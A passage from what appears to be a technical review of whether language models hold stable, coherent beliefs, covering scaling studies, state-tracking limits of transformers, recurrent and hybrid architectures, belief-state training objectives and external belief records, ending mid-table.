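SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, is an exception to the averages. Reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's mismatch rate on it from 15.0% to 20.5%, and also raised the rates of the 8- and 14-billion versions. Reasoning probably can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it gives the model more chances to switch to a different guess. The smallest Qwen 3 model without reasoning had the lowest mismatch rate on SimpleQA, at 9.1%, because it declined to answer 90% of the questions.

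### Harder to persuade or harder to correct?

A model with firm beliefs shouldn't abandon them whenever a user says something false. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts and phrased a false alternative to each in 19 ways. A user might assert that London is the capital of France, attribute the claim to a reference book, or say that their brother believes it. The researchers then asked the model whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. They counted it as following the user only if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and as keeping its own belief only if it accepted Paris and rejected London. They excluded facts that the model got wrong without the user's claim.

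Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the user less often. The trend was clearest in Gemma, whose smallest chat model followed the user almost every time. The Qwen 3 chat models followed the user at a high and fairly constant rate across sizes, except when the claim came with a source, such as a reference book or hearsay. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models may hold firmer beliefs because they have more room to store knowledge.

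Every claim in this test was false, so a model that ignored all corrections would get a perfect score. Some of the wordings also began with "Suppose", and a model that answers "London" after being asked to suppose it may only be following the instruction. A more telling result is that the gap between persuasive and unpersuasive wordings widened with size in some families, which could mean that larger models are more sensitive to how a claim is supported. But across all the models, the most persuasive wordings included commands and a tone suited to small children, neither of which is evidence that a claim is true.

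### Results that don't follow size

If scale made beliefs reliable in general, larger models should also have higher graded belief stability. This is the share of claims that a belief survives, out of all the other claims the model does not reject. Dies and colleagues tested 12 models and found no consistent relation between stability and the number of parameters or layers. Some of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about cities and drugs than larger ones in the same family. For beliefs about word meanings, size made little difference, and models of the same size could differ substantially. The researchers argue against the view that stability simply increases with capability.

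This is weaker evidence against scale than it looks. A belief survives if its probability stays above a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each model. For drugs, the threshold was 0.357 in Mistral 7B and 0.505 in Gemma 2 9B. A lower threshold is easier to stay above, so the comparison between models is rough and could hide a modest trend.

Other results point the opposite way. The reversal of Gemma's truth signals during a conversation was strongest in the largest version tested. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also found a kind of inconsistency that can grow with size. They divided models' errors into two parts:

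error = bias² + variance

As Qwen 3 models got larger, variance (inconsistency between attempts) made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions, relative to bias (making the same mistake every time). On the hardest questions, variance's share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy.

Variance can fall while its share of a model's error grows. If error falls from 40 to 10 and variance from 20 to 8, variance's share rises from 50% to 80%. Larger Qwen models made fewer errors overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions, but their remaining mistakes on hard questions may be no easier to predict. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove this inconsistency.

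### Size, training and time to think

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. A Llama 3 model with 1.24 billion parameters had a Bayesian coefficient of 0.66, close to the 0.68 of a Pythia model almost ten times larger. The Llama model is newer and learned from far more text, which suggests that data or training methods affect the coefficient. But over the course of training, Pythia models showed only a slight upward trend in the coefficient, and it was not statistically significant.

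Chat training also matters. In Du and colleagues' study, it made most models less likely to follow a false claim, but it made Qwen3-8B about 18 points more likely to do so. Dies and colleagues found that chat training usually made beliefs more stable, again with exceptions. Qwen3-235B inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift despite its size.

Reasoning changes a model's answers without changing its weights. Gemma 4 31B got the protein problem right only when it could reason first. But when Hägele and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate and had more scattered errors. A larger reasoning budget reduced the scatter slightly, so an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling.

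It doesn't matter much to the dispute over architecture which of these ingredients is responsible for the improvement. If better data and chat training were enough to make an ordinary transformer's beliefs reliable, nobody would need to redesign it. But "scale" then covers almost any improvement, and we can't infer from the size trends alone that the other improvements will follow.

### A better average and the worst case

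Someone who relies on a model's belief needs it to hold every time. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B correctly answered 72.9% of questions about common misconceptions in their original wording, but only 61.5% in every wording. Qwen 3 32B scored 81.8% and 69.8%. Both scores were higher for the larger model, but the gap between them was about the same, at 12.0 points compared with 11.4.

The gap matters more for agents, which may rely on the same belief many times. If an agent has a 1% chance of departing from a belief at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. Failures are probably not independent. Some beliefs will fail repeatedly and others never, which makes failure less likely than this in most tasks but more likely in those that depend on a fragile belief.

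### Can small open models speak for the strongest?

Most of these trends come from open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability:

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) *P*(*X* | *z*)

In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their records how far to trust them. The correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate chat and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The table gives the average gap in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for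 a probability near 50%:

| Model | Average gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average, so results from small open models probably understate how coherent the strongest models are. These two models also reasoned the least, but when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, he found no link between the length of reasoning and coherence.

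The average can hide failures on particular problems. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most problems but consistently wrong on a few, and rewording the questions didn't help. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers, so the test can flag doubtful answers even when the correct answer is unknown.

These results support the view that better models have more coherent credences, but they don't show that size is the reason, because the companies behind the two leading models don't publish their parameter counts. Potash's problems contained all the information a model needed, so a model could do well by working out each answer carefully from the prompt, without holding any belief that lasts from one chat to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules of probability much more often when Filbry and colleagues asked it about elections and wars, where it had to supply its own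 view of the world.

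## The case for a recurrent state inside the network

Information flows only upwards through a transformer's layers, however many it has. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that this makes transformers badly suited to state tracking, which means updating a record of a changing situation as new information arrives. They want to combine transformers with recurrence, so that the network's earlier internal state feeds into the next step.

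### Running out of layers

Suppose a model reads the moves of a board game and has to know the position after each one. Each position *s* depends on the previous position and the latest move *x*:

*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

If a transformer computes the first position in layer 5, later tokens can use it only from layer 6 up, because attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below. The second position therefore appears in layer 6 at the earliest, the third in layer 7, and so on. A model with 80 layers that worked this way would run out of layers after at most 80 moves. A recurrent network can feed each result back into its lower layers before processing the next move.

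The same upward flow can cause errors after a single step. Mozer and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When they asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, the model assumed he was at a river bank. They then asked whether he would find an ATM at "this bank", and it answered that this was highly likely.

A 2025 study of Gemma 2 9B by Lepori and colleagues suggests why. At the word "bank", the model's early layers represented a mixture of the financial and river meanings, and only deeper layers clearly represented the river meaning. The early layers can't use that result when they process later words. If they have already linked "bank" with "ATM", the right meaning may come too late to change the answer.

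In another example, a user asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". The fast version answered that its number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and then higher than 70. The version that reasons before answering chose 42 and correctly answered "lower" when the user guessed 60. When the user guessed 42, it answered "lower" again.

Choosing a secret number is a small intention, because the choice should constrain every later answer. But these failures are weak evidence for the depth argument. The fast version could have played without a number by keeping its answers consistent with the earlier ones, which were still in the text. The reasoning version had written its number down. Both games were far too short to use up the layers. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models are much less likely to make the "bank" mistake, and that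 developers may have trained some models to handle the number game.

### Five shuffled objects

The mathematical version of the argument is stronger. It uses a form of the shell game in which someone repeatedly rearranges five objects and the model has to report their final order. Researchers study this game so much because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other state-tracking problem in the same broad family can be converted into it.

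As Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid*, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit can solve in the same number of steps however long the input is. Tracking five shuffled objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where the number of steps can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists expect that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps.

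The task is difficult because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. If order didn't matter, a model could just count how often each swap occurred.

This theorem is about sequences of unlimited length. It doesn't rule out a transformer deep enough for every sequence it will meet in practice.

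### How transformers get by

The depth a transformer needs may grow quite slowly as its input gets longer. Take parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. A model can combine neighbouring bits in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of updating a running answer bit by bit. This way, 1,024 bits take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. The same method works for tracking shuffled objects, because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one. According to *T²MLR* (2026), which proposes a recurrent transformer, this is the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn. Mozer and colleagues reply that proofs about logarithmic depth show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

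Many problems don't need a running record, because the model can use lookbacks to retrieve earlier facts when the question arrives. It can also track several objects separately instead of keeping one record of the whole scene.

There is also evidence that a real model doesn't use one layer per update. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), CodeLlama-13B read what several boxes contained, then a series of operations that changed their contents, and finally a question about one box. If the model had applied the operations one layer at a time, probes should have detected the box's earlier contents in lower layers than its final contents, but they showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The model seemed to process the operations in parallel at the last token, so it wasn't using the method that fails when updates outnumber layers, though this doesn't show that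 its own method is reliable.

Written reasoning lets a transformer get around the depth limit, since each token it writes carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. For example, someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep repeating how two characters are related. This is mostly an objection to the inefficiency of written reasoning, and a developer willing to generate the extra tokens might not mind.

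But reasoning models still fail at long tracking problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty:

| Level | What happens to a variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets a value once | let x = 4 |
| 2 | It gets new values | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| 3 | Its new value depends on its old one | x = x + 5 |
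| 4 | It swaps values with another variable | x, y = y, x |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Recurrent designs with the same limits

Not every form of recurrence would help. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which makes it deeper, but it still processes all the tokens together. It has to compute each new state at a later stage of the loop than the previous one, so it eventually runs out of loops.

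*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) found that common state-space models, such as Mamba, are no better than transformers at the hardest tracking problems, even though each of their layers passes a state from one token to the next. These models update the state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding input from the current token. Because this update is linear, developers can train the models on a whole text in parallel. In Mamba the matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor. Multiplying by 0.5 and then 0.9 gives the same result as the reverse, so the order of the moves is hard to preserve.

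*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proved that a single diagonal layer with limited numerical precision can't track reversible moves whose order matters. Adding layers makes some of these problems solvable, such as tracking three shuffled objects, but no number of layers is enough for five. Mamba struggles even with parity, where each new 1 should reverse the answer. Multiplying by −1 would reverse it, but Mamba's factors lie between 0 and 1.

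A linear design for shuffled objects therefore needs a matrix that mixes the numbers in the state and changes with the input.

### Swapping two cups

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that can replace attention, has such a matrix. The version in Olmo Hybrid updates its state *S*, a table of numbers, as follows:

*S*ₜ = α *S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − 2β *kk*ᵀ) + *vk*ᵀ

The model calculates everything except the old state from the current token. The vector *k* has length 1 and selects a direction in the state, and *v* is the new information to write there. α is between 0 and 1 and makes old information fade. β is also between 0 and 1, and the matrix in brackets multiplies the information already stored along *k* by 1 − 2β.

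The original Gated DeltaNet used β instead of 2β, so it could shrink or erase the old information but not reverse it. Doubling β lets the multiplier, which is an eigenvalue of the matrix, go as low as −1, so researchers call this version Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues.

Two cups are enough to see the difference. Let (1, 0) mean that a ball is under the left cup and (0, 1) that it is under the right one. Choose *k* = (1, −1)/√2, which measures the difference between the cups. Then *kk*ᵀ has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and the two versions at full strength behave like this:

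| Matrix | Its rows | State after one swap, starting from (1, 0) | State after two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I* − 2*kk*ᵀ | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| *I* − *kk*ᵀ | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The first matrix swaps the cups by reversing the difference between them. The second erases the difference, and no later swap can restore it. The result looks like a credence of one half for each cup, although anyone who watched the swap would know where the ball was.

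Siems, Grazzi and colleagues found in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) that a network can learn to use this operation. They trained models with 280 million parameters on records of Python sessions that shuffled five variables and occasionally printed some of the values. An ordinary transformer and a DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues failed to learn the task. The DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned it and kept working on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

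One head in its twelfth layer consistently used the full reversal. Restricting that head to non-negative eigenvalues sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head in that layer made no difference. This is good causal evidence that the network used the head to track the variables.

### When the state is uncertain

In ordinary code, the model often can't observe everything that happens. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability ½. The credences in the two possible orders go from (1, 0) to (½, ½). If the program then prints the first variable and its value hasn't changed, the credences should return to (1, 0). As in the earlier three-state example, this requires dividing by the total probability that remains.

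A linear update can't perform this division. The network could postpone it and store numbers proportional to the credences. But if each printout rules out half the remaining probability, the total of those numbers halves each time and is below 10⁻¹⁵ after 50 printouts. Siems and colleagues show that some sequences cause such exponential shrinkage. A network that tracks facts well when they are certain may therefore be poor at tracking credences over a long text. A non-linear recurrent network can rescale the numbers as it goes.

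### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues tested Gated DeltaNet in a language model of practical size. They started from Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. To make Olmo Hybrid, they replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that have negative eigenvalues, and kept the training as similar as they could. They left the other attention layers in place because a recurrent state has a fixed size and can't hold every detail of a long text, whereas attention can look up any earlier token.

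Together, the two kinds of layer can also solve problems that neither can solve alone, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In one such problem, a program stores a long list of bits and shuffles five variables that each point to a place in the list. The model then has to output the bit that one of the variables points to, which requires both tracking the shuffles and looking up the bit.

In small models trained on such programs, the hybrid was almost perfect at tracking, at looking up bits and at a task that combined the two. The transformer did badly when there were many updates to track. The purely recurrent network looked up the right bit in a list of 128 only 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy with 128 updates fell to 36% on tracking (guessing would give 20%) and to 57% on the combined task (guessing would give 50%).

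At full size, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 49% fewer training tokens. The finished base models compare as follows:

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| RULER (long-context tasks), 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| LBPP (programming) | 17.7 | 16.8 |
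| DM Math | 23.6 | 23.4 |

For the RULER scores in the table, each model was adapted to long texts with the same method. With a different method, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens.

These gains probably don't come from tracking swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested both Olmo models, and both scored at chance on StateBench's swap problems at every length. Much smaller models with the same kind of recurrent layer learned to solve these problems when trained directly on StateBench, and could still solve them on sequences up to about ten times longer than in training. So Olmo Hybrid's design allows it to solve these problems, but its ordinary training text didn't teach it how.

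Merrill and colleagues suggest that a more expressive network learns faster because it can master more of the many small tasks contained in ordinary text. This explanation may be right, but Olmo Hybrid doesn't seem to have mastered swapping variables.

The benchmark also showed that models without negative eigenvalues learned problems such as *x* = *x* + 5, where the values wrap around at a maximum. An earlier proof had shown that such models could not solve parity, a simpler problem, but it assumed exact arithmetic. Real networks round their numbers, and the rounding can produce the alternation that parity needs.

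### Solutions that training doesn't find

Shakerinava and colleagues worked out by hand how two diagonal layers can track three shuffled objects. Yet none of the diagonal networks they trained on sequences of up to 60 moves remained accurate on much longer ones. When they started a network close to the hand-derived solution, training succeeded, and the network handled sequences at least four times longer than those in training.

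Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *M²RNN* that even Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues failed to learn to track three shuffled objects. This is surprising because closely related networks learned to track five in other experiments. The training data may partly explain the difference, because Siems and colleagues and Merrill and colleagues both used programs that revealed some values along the way.

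M²RNN has a non-linear update. Mishra and colleagues trained it on sequences of 128 moves, and it was still at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of 512. But each update has to wait for the previous one, so developers can't train such a layer on a whole text in parallel. A single M²RNN layer in a hybrid model gave most of the benefit for language modelling and slowed training by at most 6%.

The *Recurrent Looped Transformer* of Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) comes closer to what Mozer and colleagues ask for. It feeds the top layer's output at each token back into the middle of the network for the next token. The best eight-layer version, trained on sequences of 32 swaps of five objects, gave the correct final order 97% of the time after 256 swaps. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 0.85%, which is no better than guessing, since five objects have 120 possible orders.

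Zhang and colleagues also tried feeding the output back only once every four tokens. Training steps ran 2.27 times as fast, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. Tracking swaps seems to require processing the text token by token, which would make training on trillions of tokens very slow. These models had fewer than 30 million parameters and learned only artificial tasks, so it remains unclear whether the method would be worth using in a language model.

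### Training a transformer to form a belief state

Another approach leaves the transformer's final form almost unchanged but alters its training so that it summarises what it has read. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define the summary they want. A vector *v* is a belief state for the text so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, if some procedure that sees only *v* can sample the rest of the text from the correct distribution:

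*P*(*x*ₜ₊₁, …, *x*_T | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

In other words, someone who had only *v* could predict the whole future as well as someone who had read the text.

Predicting the next token perfectly provably doesn't guarantee that a model's last-layer vector is a belief state. The last layer can leave out information that matters only for later tokens, as Shai and colleagues saw in one of their small transformers. Hu and colleagues prove that training a model to predict several future tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state either, because separate predictions don't specify which tokens go together.

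Their own model has two encoders during training. The forward encoder turns the beginning of a text into a vector *F*, and the backward encoder turns the end into a vector *B*. From *F* and *B*, the model has to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Training minimises

*L* = −ln *P*(next token | *F*, *B*) − ln *P*(previous token | *F*, *B*)

If the model does this perfectly, *F* is a belief state, because the model can reconstruct a possible future using nothing from the original text except *F*. It starts with an empty ending and uses *F* to predict the last token of the text. It then adds that token to the ending, predicts the one before it, and continues until it reaches the beginning.

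### Choosing the first step

Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a centre. The model reads a list of connections and a goal, and must write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires a decision, because every later point has only one way onward. Standard transformers learn to follow the connections but choose the first step at random, so with five paths they succeed about a fifth of the time. The Belief State Transformer solved all the graphs it was tested on, including some with five paths and some with paths of 20 points. Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction reduced it to guessing.

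In a less artificial test, a Belief State Transformer and a transformer trained to fill gaps, each with about 80 million parameters, wrote the middle of short children's stories. GPT-4 preferred the Belief State Transformer's version in 64% of cases (95% confidence interval 54% to 74%). But the original method trained about 15 times more slowly than a standard transformer and predicted the next token less well. An improved version predicted the next token as well as the standard transformer, at about a quarter of its speed.

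Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose a cheaper method that doesn't need a backward encoder. A small extra network receives the transformer's last-layer vector *h*ₜ and the next token, and predicts the next vector, *h*ₜ₊₁. The loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*(next token) + λ₁ *L*(next vector) + λ₂ KL

The first part is the usual loss for predicting text. The second penalises the difference between the predicted vector and the real one, and the third penalises the difference between the token probabilities the two vectors produce. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

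If both kinds of prediction are perfect, *h*ₜ must be a belief state. It gives the probabilities for the next token, and together with that token it gives the next vector. Repeating these steps generates the rest of the text. The extra network is needed only during training.

Next-latent prediction improved accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, from 33.1% to 58.7%, but predicting several tokens at once reached 57.3%. On star graphs, next-latent prediction stayed close to 100%, even on the largest graphs, where the Belief State Transformer began to fail. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on standard tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and next-token prediction became slightly worse.

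### Would any of this make beliefs consistent?

Most of these studies measured how well models track shuffled objects, solve planning puzzles or do on standard exams. None tested whether recurrence or a compact belief state makes a model's credences coherent, its answers stable under rewording, or its goals more lasting.

The closest thing to a test of consistency used taxi routes in Manhattan. If two different routes end at the same junction and have the same destination, a model that has kept track of its position should continue both in the same way. Teoh and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer did this in 65% of cases, and one trained with next-latent prediction did it in 71%. When random detours replaced most of the turns the model had chosen, 85% of the ordinary transformer's routes were valid, compared with 95% for next-latent prediction, but training a model to predict several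 tokens at once also achieved 95%. All the models chose legal turns 100% of the time on ordinary routes, so their next-token accuracy did not reveal the inconsistency.

A belief state in this sense also need not represent what is true, because it contains whatever helps to predict the text. A model reading a flat-Earth forum could have a perfect belief state if it predicted the posts correctly. Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras might therefore reverse a recurrent model's truth signals, as it did Gemma's.

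Recurrence seems better suited to the hotel searches, in which the user's old request stayed in the text and sometimes displaced the new one. A recurrent layer could overwrite "north" with "south". If it overwrote a correct belief by mistake, however, the model might need the original text to recover it. The attention layers in a hybrid model could retrieve that text, but they could also retrieve the outdated request.

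Filbry and colleagues asked for forecasts in separate chats and got some that contradicted each other. A recurrent state wouldn't help with this, because it starts afresh with each conversation unless someone saves it.

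## The case for explicit records of beliefs and intentions outside the network

A program could save a model's forecasts and supply them at the start of the next chat, which would help the model stay consistent. Supporters of explicit records want beliefs to persist like this, but they care most about having records that people can check.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can properly audit beliefs that exist only in activations. A network has overlapping representations of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to do and what its instructions require, so the same reply can come from very different internal states. When an agent makes a false claim, its developers may be unable to tell whether a web page, a tool, another agent or its training was responsible. By then the agent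 may have saved the claim in its memory and treated it as a fact in later steps. Li and colleagues want the system to record each belief, the evidence for it, its source and what changed it.

They use "belief" as an engineering term for an evidence-based commitment that a system stores and acts on, and don't claim that the network has beliefs like a person's. Someone who thinks truth signals inside models are too fragile to count as beliefs can therefore still support explicit records, and arguably has more reason to.

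Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, add an argument about consistency. Two conversations can contain the same evidence in a different order or in different words. Bayes' rule gives the same credences for both, but a language model responds to the text, so it may act differently in each. If a program first reduced both conversations to the same short list of credences, the model would receive the same input each time.

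### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Software agents had explicit records of beliefs and intentions long before language models existed. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model began with Michael Bratman's philosophy of planning, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave it a formal logic. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes BDI reasoning as a loop. The agent revises its beliefs to fit what it observes, generates desires, which are states of the world it would like to bring about, and filters out those it can't achieve. The desires it adopts become intentions, and it selects a plan for each one. Intentions must be compatible with each other, even though desires can conflict. For example, a hotel-booking agent can want both the cheapest room and the best view, but it shouldn't intend to book two hotels for the same night.

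Rao and Georgeff described three rules for keeping an intention. Suppose the agent intends to book the Station Hotel, in the north of the city. A *blindly committed* agent keeps trying until it believes it has made the booking, even if the hotel is full. A *single-minded* agent also gives up once it believes that the booking is impossible. An *open-minded* agent gives up when it no longer has the goal too, for instance because the user now wants to stay in the south. The agent also needs a rule for how often to reconsider, because it may never finish if it does so after every step, and may waste hours on a plan that can't work if it never does. One compromise is to reconsider only when the agent revises a belief on which the plan depends.

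In most BDI software, programmers write the plans in advance. Language models can help by turning ordinary text into beliefs and by proposing new goals and plans. Many language-model agents already keep a written description of their situation and use it to choose actions, which Agiollo and Omicini compare to a BDI agent's store of beliefs. But they worry that developers are abandoning explicit beliefs and intentions because networks seem to do well without them.

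### Facts in a database

Limited-memory language models keep specific facts in a database instead of in their weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced them, then called "large memory" models, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Their model should learn from a text about Napoleon that people have birthplaces, but look up his birthplace, Ajaccio, in the database.

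Zhao and colleagues used an annotation model to mark such facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which produced 54.6 million database entries of the form (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. They put a database query before each fact in the training text. The model is trained to write the query but not to predict the answer, so training does little to make it memorise "Ajaccio". When the finished model writes a query, software finds the closest entry and inserts its value into the text.

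The queries in this design have to name an entity and a relation, which rules out many facts. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, let the model query the database with a vector. When the model produces a marker that means "a fact goes here", the software uses the activations at that marker to search a database of short passages. To make this work, training pairs each query vector *f* with the vector *q* of a written question that the fact answers, and minimises

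−ln[exp(*f* · *q* / τ) / Σₖ exp(*f* · *q*ₖ / τ)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the batch and τ is a constant. The loss is small when *f* is much closer to its own question than to the others. A matching term does the same in the other direction.

The table compares each design with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and SimpleQA consists of difficult factual questions with short answers.

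| Design and test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, 382 million parameters, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| 2026 design, 360 million parameters, SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |

Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0 on FactScore. The last column matters most for auditing. The models did so badly without the database that most of the facts they used must have come from it, where an auditor can read them. In the 2026 design, an auditor can also trace each fact to a source document but can no longer read the query that retrieved it.

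Facts are easy to delete from a database outside the network. Zhao and colleagues taught a model facts about 200 invented authors, then removed the entries for some of them from the database. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never learned about those authors, and its other abilities didn't suffer. Changing a fact along with its consequences is harder, as it is when editing the weights. If someone adds a new sibling to Prince's entry, the sibling's own entry stays the same until a person or a program updates it.

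The more common approach is to retrieve whole articles and put them in the prompt. In a 355-million-parameter model, this scored lower than the 2025 design on FactScore (20.1 against 23.9) but much higher on completing factual statements (75.8 against 58.7). However, the model's weights still contain the facts it memorised in training, so deleting an article doesn't remove them.

The network still controls when to consult the database. Forcing Feldman and colleagues' model to look something up before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. When a version trained on web text got questions about obscure subjects wrong, it was usually because it had retrieved the wrong fact.

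### Probabilities worked out by a program

A database of settled facts is little help to an agent that has to act under uncertainty. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine instead keeps a list of credences outside the language model and updates it by Bayes' rule. The model receives the credences but never the history of actions and observations, and it only chooses the next action.

Each update works like the one for hidden states described earlier, except that the agent's own actions can change the state. Let *b*(*s*) be the credence that the world is in state *s*. The engine first allows for any change that the agent's action *a* may have caused, and then takes account of the new observation *o*:

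predicted(*s*′) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

new *b*(*s*′) = *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × predicted(*s*′) / (the sum of these products over all states)

*T* is the probability that the action moves the world from *s* to *s*′, and *Z* is the probability of the observation in the new state.

The standard test is a problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. It doesn't move the tiger, so the first step changes nothing. If the agent starts at 50% and hears the tiger on the left, its credence in "left" becomes (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. Further sounds change it like this:

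| Sounds heard | Credence that the tiger is on the left | Expected points from opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

One sound isn't enough to justify opening a door, but two matching sounds are.

Chattopadhayay and Halder had GPT-4o play 40 games with the engine, 40 with no record of beliefs, and 40 in which it described its uncertainty in prose and updated the description at each turn. In both conditions without the engine, GPT-4o opened a door after the first sound in every game and chose the safe one 80% of the time, averaging −12 points. With the engine, it listened 1.45 more times on average, chose the safe door 95% of the time and averaged about +3 points. A game took 1,270 tokens with the engine and 249 with the prose description.

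The 15-point gap is a difference of only six games, and the same engine succeeded in 84% of games in a separate run of 25. There was also no clear gain on a harder problem, in which the agent attacks a network of six computers without knowing which are vulnerable. The prose tracker had the highest average score there, although the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The paper's abstract mentions six baselines and a replication on an open model, but the budget covered only two of the baselines and no replication.

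Another result is better evidence that GPT-4o used the record. When the engine ignored the sounds, the credence stayed at 50%, and the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games. Its behaviour depended on the number in the record, as Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires.

### Records that a language model writes

The Belief-State Engine needs someone to supply every probability in *T* and *Z*, which is rarely possible outside a game. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to update the record instead. It starts with two copies of a small model. The belief model receives the goal, the previous record and the latest observation, and writes a new list of claims. It gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". The action model receives the goal, this list and the latest observation, but not the earlier history.

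They train both models by reinforcement learning. The action model's reward depends only on whether it completes the task. The belief model's reward is

*R* = format × ¼ (consistency + correctness + diversity + success)

where "format" is zero if the list isn't in the required form. "Consistency" is for updates that follow from the observation, "correctness" is for claims that match the game, and "diversity" is for using the full range of labels.

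The models trained only on Quest, a text adventure game, and then played two others as well. These are the percentages of games that Qwen3-4B won:

| Version | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
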